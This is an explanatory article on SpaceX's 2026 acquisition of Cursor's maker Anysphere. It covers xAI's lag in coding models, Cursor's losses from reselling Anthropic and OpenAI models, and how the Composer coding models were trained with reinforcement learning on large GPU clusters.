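# Why SpaceX bought Cursor to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding

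## SpaceX, xAI, Cursor and the steps of the purchase

SpaceX is an American rocket, satellite and artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2002. On 14 August 2026 it completed its purchase of Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes Cursor, a tool for writing software with the help of AI models. SpaceX paid $60 billion in its own shares. It wanted a product that could compete with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI. But Cursor also offers models from both companies, so SpaceX was buying a business that depended partly on its rivals.

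### The companies and their products

Before 2026 SpaceX earned its money from rocket launches and Starlink, its satellite internet service. On 2 February 2026 it absorbed xAI, an AI company that Musk had started in 2023. xAI already owned the social network X, formerly Twitter, which it had taken over in March 2025. Musk controlled all of these companies, so the mergers rearranged his own holdings. The AI unit was called SpaceXAI until the autumn. According to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), Musk announced the new name, SpaceXSI, on 4 October, after President Trump had pushed for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

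The merger shifted SpaceX's spending toward AI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the 3 June version of the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives figures for the first quarter of 2026. The AI segment, which includes X, brought in $818 million that quarter, about 17% of the company's revenue, but accounted for $7.7 billion of capital spending, about three quarters of the total. Its operating loss was $2.5 billion, roughly twice what the Starlink segment earned.

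xAI's main physical asset is Colossus, a group of AI data centres. The glossary of SpaceX's *S-1/A#1*, an amendment filed two days earlier, places them in Memphis, Tennessee, and across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX puts their combined size at about one gigawatt, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. There xAI trains and runs Grok, its family of large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text to produce text of their own, including computer code. The first Grok came out in November 2023. By March 2026 some 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features, out of 550 million who used Grok or X at all.

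Those figures are mostly about the general public. xAI had less to offer programmers, though it had tried. In 2025 it released grok-code-fast-1, which SiliconANGLE (2026) described as built to power AI code editors, and in the spring of 2026 it was preparing its own coding agent, Grok Build. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps while a programmer supervises. A report of early access in May, reposted on longform.social, described Grok Build as a direct competitor to Claude Code and Codex with a similar layout.

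Accounts of Anysphere's age differ because some count from its founding and others from its first product. Daily Sabah's *Fresh off IPO, SpaceX to buy AI coding platform Cursor for $60B* dates the founding to 2022. Blockport's *SpaceX gets option to buy AI coding firm Cursor for $60B* names the four founders as Michael Truell, Aman Sanger, Sualeh Asif and Arvid Lunnemark, all students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and dates the first product to March 2023. Cursor started as a code editor, a program for reading and writing code, with an AI model that suggested the next few lines. It now also runs coding agents. Anysphere trains its own coding models, called Composer, but also lets users pick other companies' models in Cursor, a practice known as model neutrality.

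Anthropic built Claude Code around its own Claude models, and OpenAI built Codex around its own GPT models, so each company makes both the tool and the model inside it. After the purchase, the technology site tbreak described the coding market as three "vertically integrated stacks", with SpaceX as the third. How accurate that description is depends on who owns each part.

### One coding request, from prompt to fix

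Suppose a developer at an online shop opens Cursor and types, "The checkout adds the wrong tax for customers in Norway. Find out why and fix it." The harness, which is the software around the model, receives this prompt first. It adds standing instructions, some of the shop's files and a list of tools the model may use, such as searching the project, editing a file or running a command. It then sends everything over the internet to the model the developer has chosen.

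The model is a very large set of numbers that turns one stretch of text into another. It cannot open a file or run a program, so its first output is probably a request, in a format the harness can read, to search the project for the code that calculates tax. The harness runs the search and sends back the results. The model then outputs a request for one of the files, and after receiving it, a proposed change and a request to run the shop's automatic tests. Two of them fail. The harness sends the error messages back to the model, which generates another attempt. A hard task can take dozens of these rounds, and the accumulated text can exceed what the model can process at once. Anysphere trained Composer 2, its spring 2026 model, to condense the earlier text into a short summary when it nears that limit, according to SiliconANGLE.

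Each answer from the model costs money because it occupies expensive processors (GPUs) in a data centre. Running a model is called inference, as opposed to training, which produces the model. Suppliers measure inference in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and usually charge by the token. An agent that searches, edits and tests code uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers one question.

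When the tests pass, the harness shows the developer which lines have changed. The developer accepts them, rejects them, or keeps some and rewrites the rest. Usage data is the record of this process, including the prompt, the failed attempts and the lines the developer kept. The model's supplier receives the text that the harness sends, but only the tool's owner can see what the developer finally did with the answer.

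Such records are useful for post-training, which trains a model for particular tasks after it has learned from a broad mass of text and code. For coding, much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The tax error makes a good exercise because it is a real problem from a real project, and a computer can check the result by running the tests.

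Before the purchase, several companies were involved in this one request. Anysphere owned the editor and the harness, and held the usage data. It also owned the model if the developer had chosen Composer. If the developer had chosen Claude, Anysphere was reselling Anthropic's model. Since 14 August, SpaceX has owned the editor, the harness, Composer and Grok, along with the data centres where Grok runs. Developers can still choose Claude or GPT, which SpaceX does not own.

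Anthropic owns its coding tool and its model, but it rents part of its computing power from SpaceX, its competitor. In May 2026 it agreed to rent about 325,000 GPUs in SpaceX's Colossus for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. When a developer selects a Claude model in Cursor, a SpaceX product, Anthropic may therefore process the request in a SpaceX data centre.

### From partnership to new name

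The purchase took a little under four months from announcement to closing, and joint work on models began well before SpaceX owned anything.

On Tuesday 21 April, SpaceX disclosed that it had an option to buy Cursor (Reuters, 2026). Some accounts give 22 April, probably because it was already past midnight in Europe; Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) is time-stamped 12:33 a.m. UTC. SpaceX could buy the company later in the year for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the work the two did together. It said they aimed to create "the world's best coding and knowledge work AI". Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* traced the option in the merger agreement to 19 April, two days before the announcement. The option came with a compute agreement, under which SpaceX would supply Cursor's developer, Anysphere, with GPU capacity and the two would improve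 existing models, including Grok, and perhaps develop new ones. Bloomberg described the deal as part of Musk's efforts to catch up in coding tools. Franco Granda, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, was blunter, discussing it in *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) under the heading "An admission that xAI is behind".

SpaceX was preparing to go public at the time. It had filed confidentially on 1 April and published its prospectus on 20 May. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) highlighted SpaceX's net loss of $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, and a further loss of $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the same prospectus, SpaceX presented Cursor to investors as a possible acquisition and Anthropic as a very large customer, which Fortune (2026) took as a sign of "risky interdependencies" in the AI business.

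SpaceX priced its shares at $135, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June. The offering had raised about $85.7 billion when it closed on 15 June, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Musk kept about 82% of the votes. SpaceX's shares now had a public market price, and the company soon used them as payment.

SpaceX announced the merger agreement on 16 June, the day after the offering closed. Citing the company's filing, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reported that a SpaceX subsidiary called X67 Inc. would merge into Anysphere, which would survive as a wholly owned subsidiary. The deal still needed regulators' approval.

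SpaceX and Cursor were already working together before the purchase closed. On 8 July SpaceX released Grok 4.5, a model for coding and agent work. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), SpaceX described it as "trained alongside Cursor" and offered it on every Cursor plan from the first day. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, and the purchase closed two days later. Cursor (2026) described the closing as the end of a process that began with the April partnership. It named access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" as the main gain and promised customers more capable models at lower cost.

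On 30 November SpaceX renamed Cursor Grok Build, a name that had belonged to xAI's own coding agent. In anything written before that date, Grok Build means xAI's agent, which developers ran by typing commands in a terminal. Since then it has mainly meant the former Cursor. The terminal tool survives as a companion, and Faisal (2026), in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*, reported that it now runs on Cursor's harness. SpaceX therefore kept its own brand and Anysphere's engineering, which is some indication that it thought Cursor's harness was better. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) listed models from Anthropic, Google and, for the time being, OpenAI among those on offer, as a 12 November cutoff for OpenAI's models had been postponed with no new date.

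### SpaceX's case for the purchase

In its prospectus, SpaceX called the arrangement with Cursor an extension of its strategy to "vertically integrate compute infrastructure, models, and applications". A company integrates vertically when it takes over successive stages of production that it could have left to suppliers or customers. SpaceX has done this successfully before. It built reusable rockets, used them to launch its own satellites, and sold internet access from those satellites directly to the public. In 2025 the Starlink segment brought in $11.4 billion of the company's $18.7 billion in revenue and was the only one of the three segments to make an operating profit. In the AI version of this plan, Colossus corresponds to the rockets, Grok to the satellites, and Cursor to the internet service that people pay for.

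The comparison with Starlink is limited because SpaceX built Starlink itself but bought Cursor with its habits and customers already formed. Cursor users can also switch to a competitor's models from a menu inside the app, an option Starlink subscribers don't have with satellites.

SpaceX gave several reasons for focusing on coding. Programmers use AI tools often and for work that matters, and the tools yield structured data with quick feedback, much of which a computer can verify. Heavy use also creates steady demand for inference, and so for data centres. SpaceX was more confident about some benefits than others. It wrote that it *expected* Cursor's data to improve its models, and that it *believed* its computing power could help Cursor give users faster and better service. On the third benefit, getting Grok in front of more developers, it said only that the collaboration *may* speed up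 its AI strategy. Lawyers choose such verbs with care, and they chose these when SpaceX held only an option to buy Cursor, so the passage is a case for working with Cursor as much as for owning it.

Behind these reasons is SpaceX's broader argument that the cost of a token depends mainly on the price of computing power. A company with cheaper tokens can train more often, let its models work longer on each problem and charge users less. Better and cheaper models attract more users, whose demand justifies more data centres. Cursor supplies users who consume a great many tokens. In its prospectus, SpaceX estimated its total possible market at $28.5 trillion a year, of which $22.7 trillion was AI applications for businesses. The second figure is around a fifth of the world's annual output and is hardly reliable as a forecast, but it indicates where SpaceX expected to find most of its customers.

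The plan could fail in several ways. Models trained on Colossus have to be ones that developers will choose, for quality or price, when Cursor also offers Claude and GPT. Cursor's usage data has to add something to Grok that xAI could not easily have got elsewhere. Customers, including large companies with a say over which tools their programmers use, have to stay with Cursor under its new owner. Anthropic and OpenAI have to keep selling models to a competitor, or Cursor has to keep its users without them. SpaceX did not mention this supply of models when it summed up Cursor's attractions for investors. Even if all of that works out, SpaceX could have had the joint research for $10 billion, so ownership has to add enough to justify the other $50 billion.

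## What xAI and Cursor each lacked

When SpaceX took its option on Cursor in April 2026, xAI owned one of the world's largest groups of data centres, but few programmers chose its models. Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, had programmers as customers, but it bought much of what it sold them from Anthropic and OpenAI. For much of the previous year, it had also spent more on providing the service than customers paid for it. Each company had something the other needed, but neither had a coding model clearly as good as the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a merger would not by itself supply one.

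### Grok's position in coding

In the second week of March, about a month after SpaceX absorbed xAI, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (2026). He also acknowledged that Grok was behind its rivals in coding and held a company-wide meeting about catching up, according to Particle News' *Musk begins xAI rebuild after founder exodus and coding shortfalls*. In April Michael Nicolls, a senior vice president who worked on Starlink, took over at xAI. He described it as "clearly behind" the competition in an internal memo quoted in Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. Nicolls had little reason to exaggerate xAI's weakness to its own engineers, except perhaps to make them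 work faster.

Outside assessments agreed. Ashley (2026), an analyst at the research firm Futurum, wrote on 29 April in *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* that Grok still trailed the Claude and GPT models on agentic coding benchmarks, which are standard sets of programming tasks that a model must complete by itself using tools. Ashley gave no scores, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Cursor’s crossroads* that by March, Anysphere's own model, Composer, had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on some benchmarks, while Composer 2 had come in behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If both accounts are right, a start-up with far less computing power had come closer to the leaders in coding than xAI had. Benchmarks can overstate the ability of a model trained on similar tasks, so this rough comparison is weaker evidence than it looks.

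xAI also did badly at getting programmers to use its models. Its own staff frequently used Claude to write code, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Gizmodo's *Not ‘Used to Losing’*. They had easy access to Grok and good reason to prefer it. The venture investor Tunguz wrote in April that many people had once used Grok's models but that their popularity had collapsed earlier in the year.

xAI was also late with a coding agent. Anthropic had released Claude Code as a "research preview" in February 2025. Developers took it up slowly at first, but by the beginning of 2026 its run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a year, was $2.5 billion. Grok Build, xAI's agent at the time, reached early testers in May 2026, fifteen months after Claude Code. By then the leading products had been through several generations of models, and their makers had more than a year of experience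 with how agents fail in real projects.

In court in late April, Musk also called xAI "the smallest of the AI companies", according to IBTimes UK's *'OpenAI Is Coke, Grok Is RC Cola'*. This remark deserves less weight because he was suing OpenAI at the time, and it may have suited him to make his own AI company look like a minor competitor.

### Departures, and two hires from Cursor

xAI was meanwhile losing the people who might have closed the gap. Eleven people had founded the company with Musk. About half of the founding team had left by mid-February, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Consolidates xAI Operations Amid Co-Founder Departures and Cultural Realignment* (2026). Nine of the eleven had gone by 16 March, along with about a dozen senior engineers. By 7 May Musk was the only founder left, and the finance chief, Anthony Armstrong, had gone too, according to Wayt's *SpaceX and xAI* (2026),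 an organisation chart of the merged company.

Musk presented the exits as part of a planned reorganisation, telling staff in February that some people are better suited to the early stages of a venture than the later ones. This is probably partly true, since the merger was meant to bring a research company into line with SpaceX's faster engineering culture. But the Financial Times, as summarised by Particle News, reported that executives from SpaceX and Tesla had audited xAI and dismissed people over weak results, and that employees described burnout and damaged morale.

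What happened to Macrohard also makes an orderly plan seem unlikely. Macrohard was xAI's largest AI project, an attempt to build an agent that could do anything an office worker can do. Its leader, Toby Pohlen, left weeks after taking the job, and xAI reportedly paused the project.

These losses mattered because researchers decide which data to use, which attempts to reward in reinforcement learning and when to abandon a training run that is going badly. A wrong decision can waste months of work on thousands of GPUs. *Cursor and SpaceX* (2026), a kwokchain essay published two days after the option became public, described xAI's research leadership as "entirely hollowed out" since the merger. xAI could still buy more GPUs, but it had fewer people who knew how to use them to improve Grok.

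Musk looked for replacements partly among candidates xAI had turned away. He apologised on X to those refused an offer or even an interview, and said that he and Baris Akis, the head of talent, were going back through old applications. He also hired two senior engineers from Anysphere, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, who joined xAI in March to strengthen its work on code. Garfinkle counted them among the important people Anysphere had recently lost.

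A month later, SpaceX had an option to buy all of Anysphere. Within weeks, Cursor staff were visiting xAI's offices to meet employees and discuss their work, two people with direct knowledge told The Information. More people then left xAI, some of them through staff cuts. The sequence suggests that SpaceX saw Anysphere partly as a replacement for the team it was losing, although the visits may not have caused the cuts.

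But recruitment cannot explain most of the price. *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025) reported that Anysphere had around 150 employees in August 2025. At that size, $60 billion would come to $400 million per employee. Even if the company had since grown tenfold, the figure would be $40 million. Employees can also leave. Gizmodo, citing The Information, reported that 45 left Cursor between April and late August, though Cursor hired more people than it lost.

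### Musk's address on 14 August

On the day SpaceX announced that it had completed the purchase, Musk told Cursor's staff in a video meeting that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. The account came from five unnamed insiders. According to Gizmodo's retelling, Musk contrasted the AI unit with Tesla and SpaceX, which he called dominant in their markets, and praised Anthropic. He also said that AI models would certainly become too advanced for people to control, and gave this as a reason for SpaceX to build the technology before other companies did.

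The timing is odd because Grok had just had its best week in a long time. Grok 4.6, released two days earlier, scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported the result on 13 August and counted SpaceX among AI's leading companies again. Peers' *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* reported that in July Musk had rated Grok 4.5, the first model trained with Cursor, as roughly comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

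Both descriptions can be true, because the index measures general ability and Musk's complaint was that Grok was not the leader in its market. A company can catch up on tests within months and still have few customers, because programmers have settled on other tools and their employers have signed contracts. If that was Grok's problem by August, a better model alone would not have solved it, and SpaceX had more reason to want Cursor's existing users. Musk was also addressing new employees whom he wanted to work hard, which gave him a reason to stress Grok's weaknesses.

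He apparently still held this view in November, when he reportedly renamed an internal chat group for AI engineers "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) linked the name to his criticism of the unit's progress and its use of computing power. By then SpaceX was renting data centre capacity to Google as well as Anthropic, and had scaled back some of its own AI projects.

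Musk, as chief executive and controlling shareholder, has the final say over the combined work. Cursor's staff moved onto the AI unit's internal messaging system in August. Nicolls ran that unit when Wayt updated the organisation chart in May.

### The costs of reselling a competitor's model

Programmers liked Cursor, and its sales were growing fast, but Anysphere's commercial weakness was that it passed on a large part of each payment to the companies whose models it resold.

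Most software costs very little to supply to one more customer. A company selling it by subscription therefore keeps 70% to 80% of its revenue after paying the direct costs of providing the service, a share called the gross margin, as Dotan noted. Cursor's direct costs are much higher because Anysphere pays for every token that an outside model reads or writes. Its subscribers mostly paid a fixed monthly price, so a developer who used Cursor all day brought in no more money than one who opened it twice a week, but cost far more to serve.

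Suppose the Norwegian tax fix from the previous section takes 500,000 tokens of reading and 10,000 of writing. The reading count is high because the harness sends much of the same text back to the model in every round. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the task costs $1.65. A developer on a $20 plan can run twelve of these tasks a month before Anysphere starts to lose money. One who runs three every working day, or about 60 a month, costs Anysphere $99.

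If the company that made the model also sells a coding agent, and running the model costs it a third of the price it charges others, the same 60 tasks cost it $33. The table compares what each seller would have left if both charged $40 a month. It also includes a case where Anysphere uses a cheaper model of its own, at 40 cents a task.

| Seller of the coding agent | Cost of 60 tasks | Left from a $40 subscription |
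|---|---|---|
| Anysphere, reselling an outside model | $99 | −$59 |
| The company that made the outside model | $33 | $7 |
| Anysphere, using its own model | $24 | $16 |

Every figure in the example is invented except the $20 and $40 prices, which match plans that Sacra, a research firm, listed for Cursor. Actual bills are usually lower because suppliers discount text that a model has already read, and most subscribers use less than this one. A reseller can also limit usage or send easy requests to a cheaper model. But it is still at a disadvantage because its costs include its supplier's profit. Garfinkle compared this to paying retail for models that Anthropic gets wholesale.

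Cursor's most expensive individual plan could add to its losses. Sacra listed an Ultra plan at $200 a month, with twenty times the usage of the $20 Pro plan. If a full Pro allowance cost Anysphere $20 to supply, a full Ultra allowance would cost it $400, twice the plan's price. Such a plan makes money only if most subscribers leave much of their allowance unused, and developers who choose the largest plan are the least likely to do so. Dotan's sources said that the biggest losses in 2025 came from a small group of individual developers who used their subscriptions very heavily.

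A supplier with its own agent can also choose to lower that agent's price. Garfinkle reported that Anthropic was offering Claude Code for less than Cursor could reasonably match, and one venture investor said that Anthropic was "trying to drown out Cursor". The investor was anonymous, and the low prices may instead have reflected lower costs or an ordinary wish to win customers, which was why Anysphere was underpricing its own product. It is also hard to know how much of a rival's low price is a subsidy, because only the rival knows what its subscribers cost to serve.

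TBPN Digest's *Cursor's unit economics problem* (2025) said this left Anysphere to either keep offering the best models and absorb the cost, or switch to cheaper ones and lose users. It added that while the plans were unlimited, nobody could tell whether people valued Cursor itself or just cheap access to expensive models. This matters for SpaceX because users who came for underpriced Claude might not stay for Grok.

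Anysphere tried several ways around the problem. In August 2025 it added OpenAI's GPT-5 on launch day, which Dotan thought might reduce its reliance on Anthropic. A second supplier gives a buyer some bargaining power, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, had its own coding agent. In *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, Ding listed other attempts, including tools for business users outside programming, features for designing user interfaces, and models that anyone can download and run. Ding thought that the first two either failed to catch on or did not improve margins, and that the downloadable models were still not good enough for the hardest coding tasks.

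Selling to large companies worked better. They paid a fee for each employee plus charges for usage, so revenue rose with costs. By April 2026, these accounts were making a gross profit, according to Sacra, while individual accounts were still losing money.

### How bad the margins were

Reports of Anysphere's gross margin vary. Ding's sources said that it was slightly positive for at least the first year. By August 2025 it was negative. The Information reported that it was minus 23% in the quarter that ended in January 2026, meaning Anysphere spent $1.23 on direct costs for every dollar of revenue. In March, one of its backers described the loss more loosely to Garfinkle as burning $1 to make 90 cents, and said that this wasn't a business.

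Growth alone could not fix Cursor's negative gross margin, because each additional sale added to the loss. Costs had to fall or prices had to rise, and by spring that seems to have happened. In April, The Next Web (2026) reported a slight gross profit and credited Composer and cheaper outside models. But in June, Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* still put the margin at about minus 20%.

Asplund may have been relying on older figures. Another possible explanation is accounting. The Information reported that some AI start-ups, including Cursor, count part of their inference spending as marketing. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 and spends $120 on inference, including $25 on people trying the product. Its gross margin is minus 20% if it counts all $120 as a direct cost, but plus 5% if it counts the $25 as marketing. It loses the same amount of money either way. The reported return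 to profit is therefore encouraging but doesn't settle whether Cursor had become a sound business.

Anysphere was not close to running out of money. Dotan reported that it had about $1 billion in cash in August 2025 and modest monthly spending, and investors put in more later that year. The longer-term danger was that its suppliers could keep improving their own agents with profits that came partly from Cursor's customers, and Anysphere could not respond by cutting prices without increasing its losses.

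### Why Anysphere wanted its own models

The spread of coding agents made the problem more urgent. Cursor had built its reputation as an editor, but Anysphere's president, Oskar Schulz, told Garfinkle that an editor was no longer the right form for the product and that 95% of Cursor's users were already using agents. An agent's success depends more on the model and less on the editor around it, so more of the product's value was coming from the part that Anysphere bought from other companies. Asplund wrote that the company declared a state of emergency and made training its own model the priority.

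With its own model, Anysphere pays for GPUs instead of buying tokens at a price that includes a competitor's profit. It can reduce the number of GPUs it needs by making the model smaller or more specialised, and no supplier can raise the model's price or withdraw it. In the illustrative table, Anysphere loses $59 on a heavy user when it buys tokens and keeps $16 when it runs its own model.

The table leaves out the upfront cost of training. Using the same invented figures, each heavy user costs $75 a month less on Anysphere's own model, or $900 a year. If training cost $500 million, the company would need about 556,000 heavy users for a year to earn it back. It would then have to train again, because competitors would have released something better. A cheap model that handles routine work can pay for itself at a fairly small scale. Matching the best models is much harder, and kwokchain estimated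 that the computing alone would cost billions, "if you can even get the compute".

When Cursor announced the April partnership, it similarly wrote that it had wanted to push training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". Every version of Composer had used more computing power than the last and had been noticeably better as a result. One update, for example, increased reinforcement learning more than twentyfold. Reinforcement learning for coding takes a lot of computing power because the model makes many attempts, each a complete session of searching, editing and testing. Training and serving customers also compete for the same GPUs.

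Money alone might not have gotten Anysphere enough computing power. It raised $3.3 billion in 2025 and was about to raise more when it made the deal with SpaceX. But a few companies owned the largest groups of GPUs, and most of them had their own models or coding tools to run on them. SpaceX was unusual because it had a lot of computing power but a weak position in coding. When the purchase closed, Cursor promised stronger and cheaper models, which it had been unable to get from its suppliers.

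### Weakness or a good fit

Evidence from inside xAI supports Granda's description of the deal as an admission that the company was behind. The deal could be read as a similar admission by Anysphere. In March its chief executive, Michael Truell, told Garfinkle that he wanted to build a "long-lasting, independent, generational company". A month later he had given SpaceX the right to buy it. The $60 billion price may have changed his mind, but Anysphere would have had less need to give up its independence if it could have paid for its own training.

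Others thought the two companies were a good match. Ashley argued that the deal solved Cursor's problems with computing power and margins, and gave SpaceX revenue and credibility in AI before its stock market listing. kwokchain called SpaceX the "perfect complement" to Cursor, which in this account thought it could compete with the best but lacked the means. Tunguz argued that success in coding agents takes computing power, models and distribution, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had all three. xAI had the computing power, and Cursor had the distribution because it could reach large numbers of programmers.

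The companies complemented each other in computing power and distribution, but both were behind in models. xAI's Grok was behind in coding, and Anysphere's Composer was cheap and good but had not displaced Claude and GPT. They were betting that Anysphere's engineers, with enough GPUs, could produce a model that neither company had managed to build alone. Grok 4.6's score in August is the best early evidence for the bet, but it is limited because the index is not mainly a test of coding, and because xAI was rebuilding anyway and might have improved without Cursor.

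The purchase also solved less of Cursor's cost problem than Ashley suggests. Ashley wrote that Cursor, which had bought computing power from adversaries, would now get it at an internal price. This is true only of the models SpaceX runs itself. When a developer chooses Claude, SpaceX still has to pay Anthropic for the tokens.

SpaceX's own GPUs aren't free to use either. Anthropic's rent works out to about $3,800 a month per GPU. If SpaceX could find another tenant at that price, it gives up that much rent for every GPU it assigns to Cursor. SpaceX now bears the computing cost that Cursor previously had to pay itself.

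## Computing power and jointly trained models

AI researchers have repeatedly found that training a model with more computing power usually improves it, by an amount they can roughly predict. The case for combining Anysphere's engineers with SpaceX's GPUs rests on this finding. Anysphere had measured the effect in its own work before the deal. SpaceX then released three new Grok models between July and September 2026, which improved quickly, but Anthropic and OpenAI kept improving their models too.

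### How Anysphere built Composer

Anysphere promoted its first coding model, Composer 1, mainly for its speed, describing it as "4x faster than similarly intelligent models". Composer 1 was a mixture-of-experts model, which has many groups of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only a few groups for each token. This greatly reduces the computation needed to run a large model.

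Anysphere built Composer 2, released in March 2026, from a model that another company had already trained. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies it as Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. The team chose it after testing candidate models' knowledge of programming, how well they predicted Anysphere's own code and how efficiently they ran.

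Training then had two phases. In the first, called continued pretraining, the model was trained to predict the next token in a large body of text, mostly code. Its average prediction error, or loss, fell by about the same amount each time the computing power doubled. More computing power therefore kept helping, but each improvement of the same size required twice as much of it as the one before.

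To test whether a lower loss leads to a better coding agent, the team gave three copies of a smaller model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining. Each copy then received the same short tuning and the same run of reinforcement learning. The copies with a lower loss earned higher rewards on coding tasks. This is fairly direct evidence that using more computing power in continued pretraining produces better agents after reinforcement learning, although a test on three versions of a small model can't show how long the effect lasts.

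The second phase was reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of Cursor, with the same harness and tools that customers use. The model attempted each problem several times. Software scored each attempt, and training strengthened whatever led to above-average scores. If two of four attempts fix the Norwegian tax error and score 1, and the other two fail and score 0, the average is 0.5. The successful attempts then count as +0.5 and the failures as −0.5.

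Many developers also divide these numbers by the spread of scores in the group. Anysphere left that step out because it can exaggerate trivial differences. Suppose all four attempts work, but two have slightly tidier code and score 1.01 instead of 1. Each score is only 0.005 from the average, but the spread is also 0.005, so dividing by it gives +1 and −1. Success and failure in the earlier group also become +1 and −1, so the model would learn as much from a trivial difference in style as from whether the code worked.

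The team also wanted quick answers to easy requests without discouraging long work on hard ones, so it subtracted a penalty from the reward. The penalty is C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q)), where x measures effort, such as tokens and tool calls, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 2, for example, the penalty is x/(1 + x), so going from one unit of effort to two adds 0.17, while going from 20 to 21 adds only 0.002.

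During training, the model began writing long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, and sometimes it used only the terminal and ignored its other tools. The staff had to notice these habits and add new rewards to discourage them. They also never trained on the same prompt twice, so a longer run needed more tasks as well as more GPUs.

Anysphere tested its models on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests. The instructions are also much shorter and vaguer. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench. It scored 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers bugs in several programming languages, and 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line work.

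Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May, with the same base model and 25 times as many synthetic tasks, which Anysphere generated instead of taking from real work. According to Digital Applied (2026), it scored 11, 6 and 7 percentage points higher than Composer 2 on the same three tests. It scored 63.2% on CursorBench, just behind Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 64.8%, and cost around 50 cents a task, compared with $7 for Opus. The 11-point gain implies that Composer 2 scored only about 52% on this version of CursorBench. Anysphere regularly makes the test harder, so scores from different versions aren't comparable.

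DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reported that Composer 2.5 also did well in an outside ranking, the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, where it came third overall and second for both time and cost per task. The model cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Anysphere achieved these results starting from a free base model, at most four weeks after the SpaceX partnership became public.

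It is hard to say how much of this was Anysphere's own achievement. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart that attributed 85% of the model's total computing power to Anysphere's training and 7.5% each to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. But these shares don't measure how much each contributed to the model's ability. Moonshot had also done the research that made the base model good, and Anysphere got the result for free.

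### What Colossus added

Anysphere's next step was to train its own base model. Cursor wrote on its Composer 2.5 page that it was working with SpaceX to train a much larger model from scratch, using ten times the total computing power. They would use the "million H100-equivalents" of Colossus II, the newer part of SpaceX's data centres.

The industry measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A million H100 equivalents can be far fewer than a million GPUs. If a newer chip does 2.5 times the arithmetic of an H100, SpaceX would need only 400,000 of them. The conversion rate depends on numerical precision, because newer chips gain most at low precision. It also doesn't account for memory or the network between chips, either of which can limit performance.

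By a common rule of thumb, training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which also has 32 billion active parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or around 3 × 10^24 operations. If that was 7.5% of the total for Composer 2.5, then Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10^25 operations, and a model trained with ten times as many would need 4 × 10^26. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, though a large training run might achieve only 40% of that. At that rate, a million H100s would finish in about 12 days, and 100,000 would take almost four months.

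However, several projects share the site. Musk said in April that Colossus II was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

Extra chips are most useful in pretraining because the work is easy to split among them. Each group of GPUs processes different text, and the groups combine their results after every step. Generating synthetic data and serving customers are also easy to split up, since one request rarely depends on another.

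Reinforcement learning is harder to divide across GPUs. A larger cluster can make thousands of attempts at the tax error at once, but in each attempt the model has to wait for test results before choosing its next action. If an attempt takes three hours, ten times as many GPUs produce ten times as many attempts, but each still takes three hours. When training Composer 2, Anysphere reduced the waiting by continuing to train while attempts were under way and switching those attempts to the updated model partway through. This keeps the GPUs busy, but the model then learns partly from actions an older version took, which can make training unstable.

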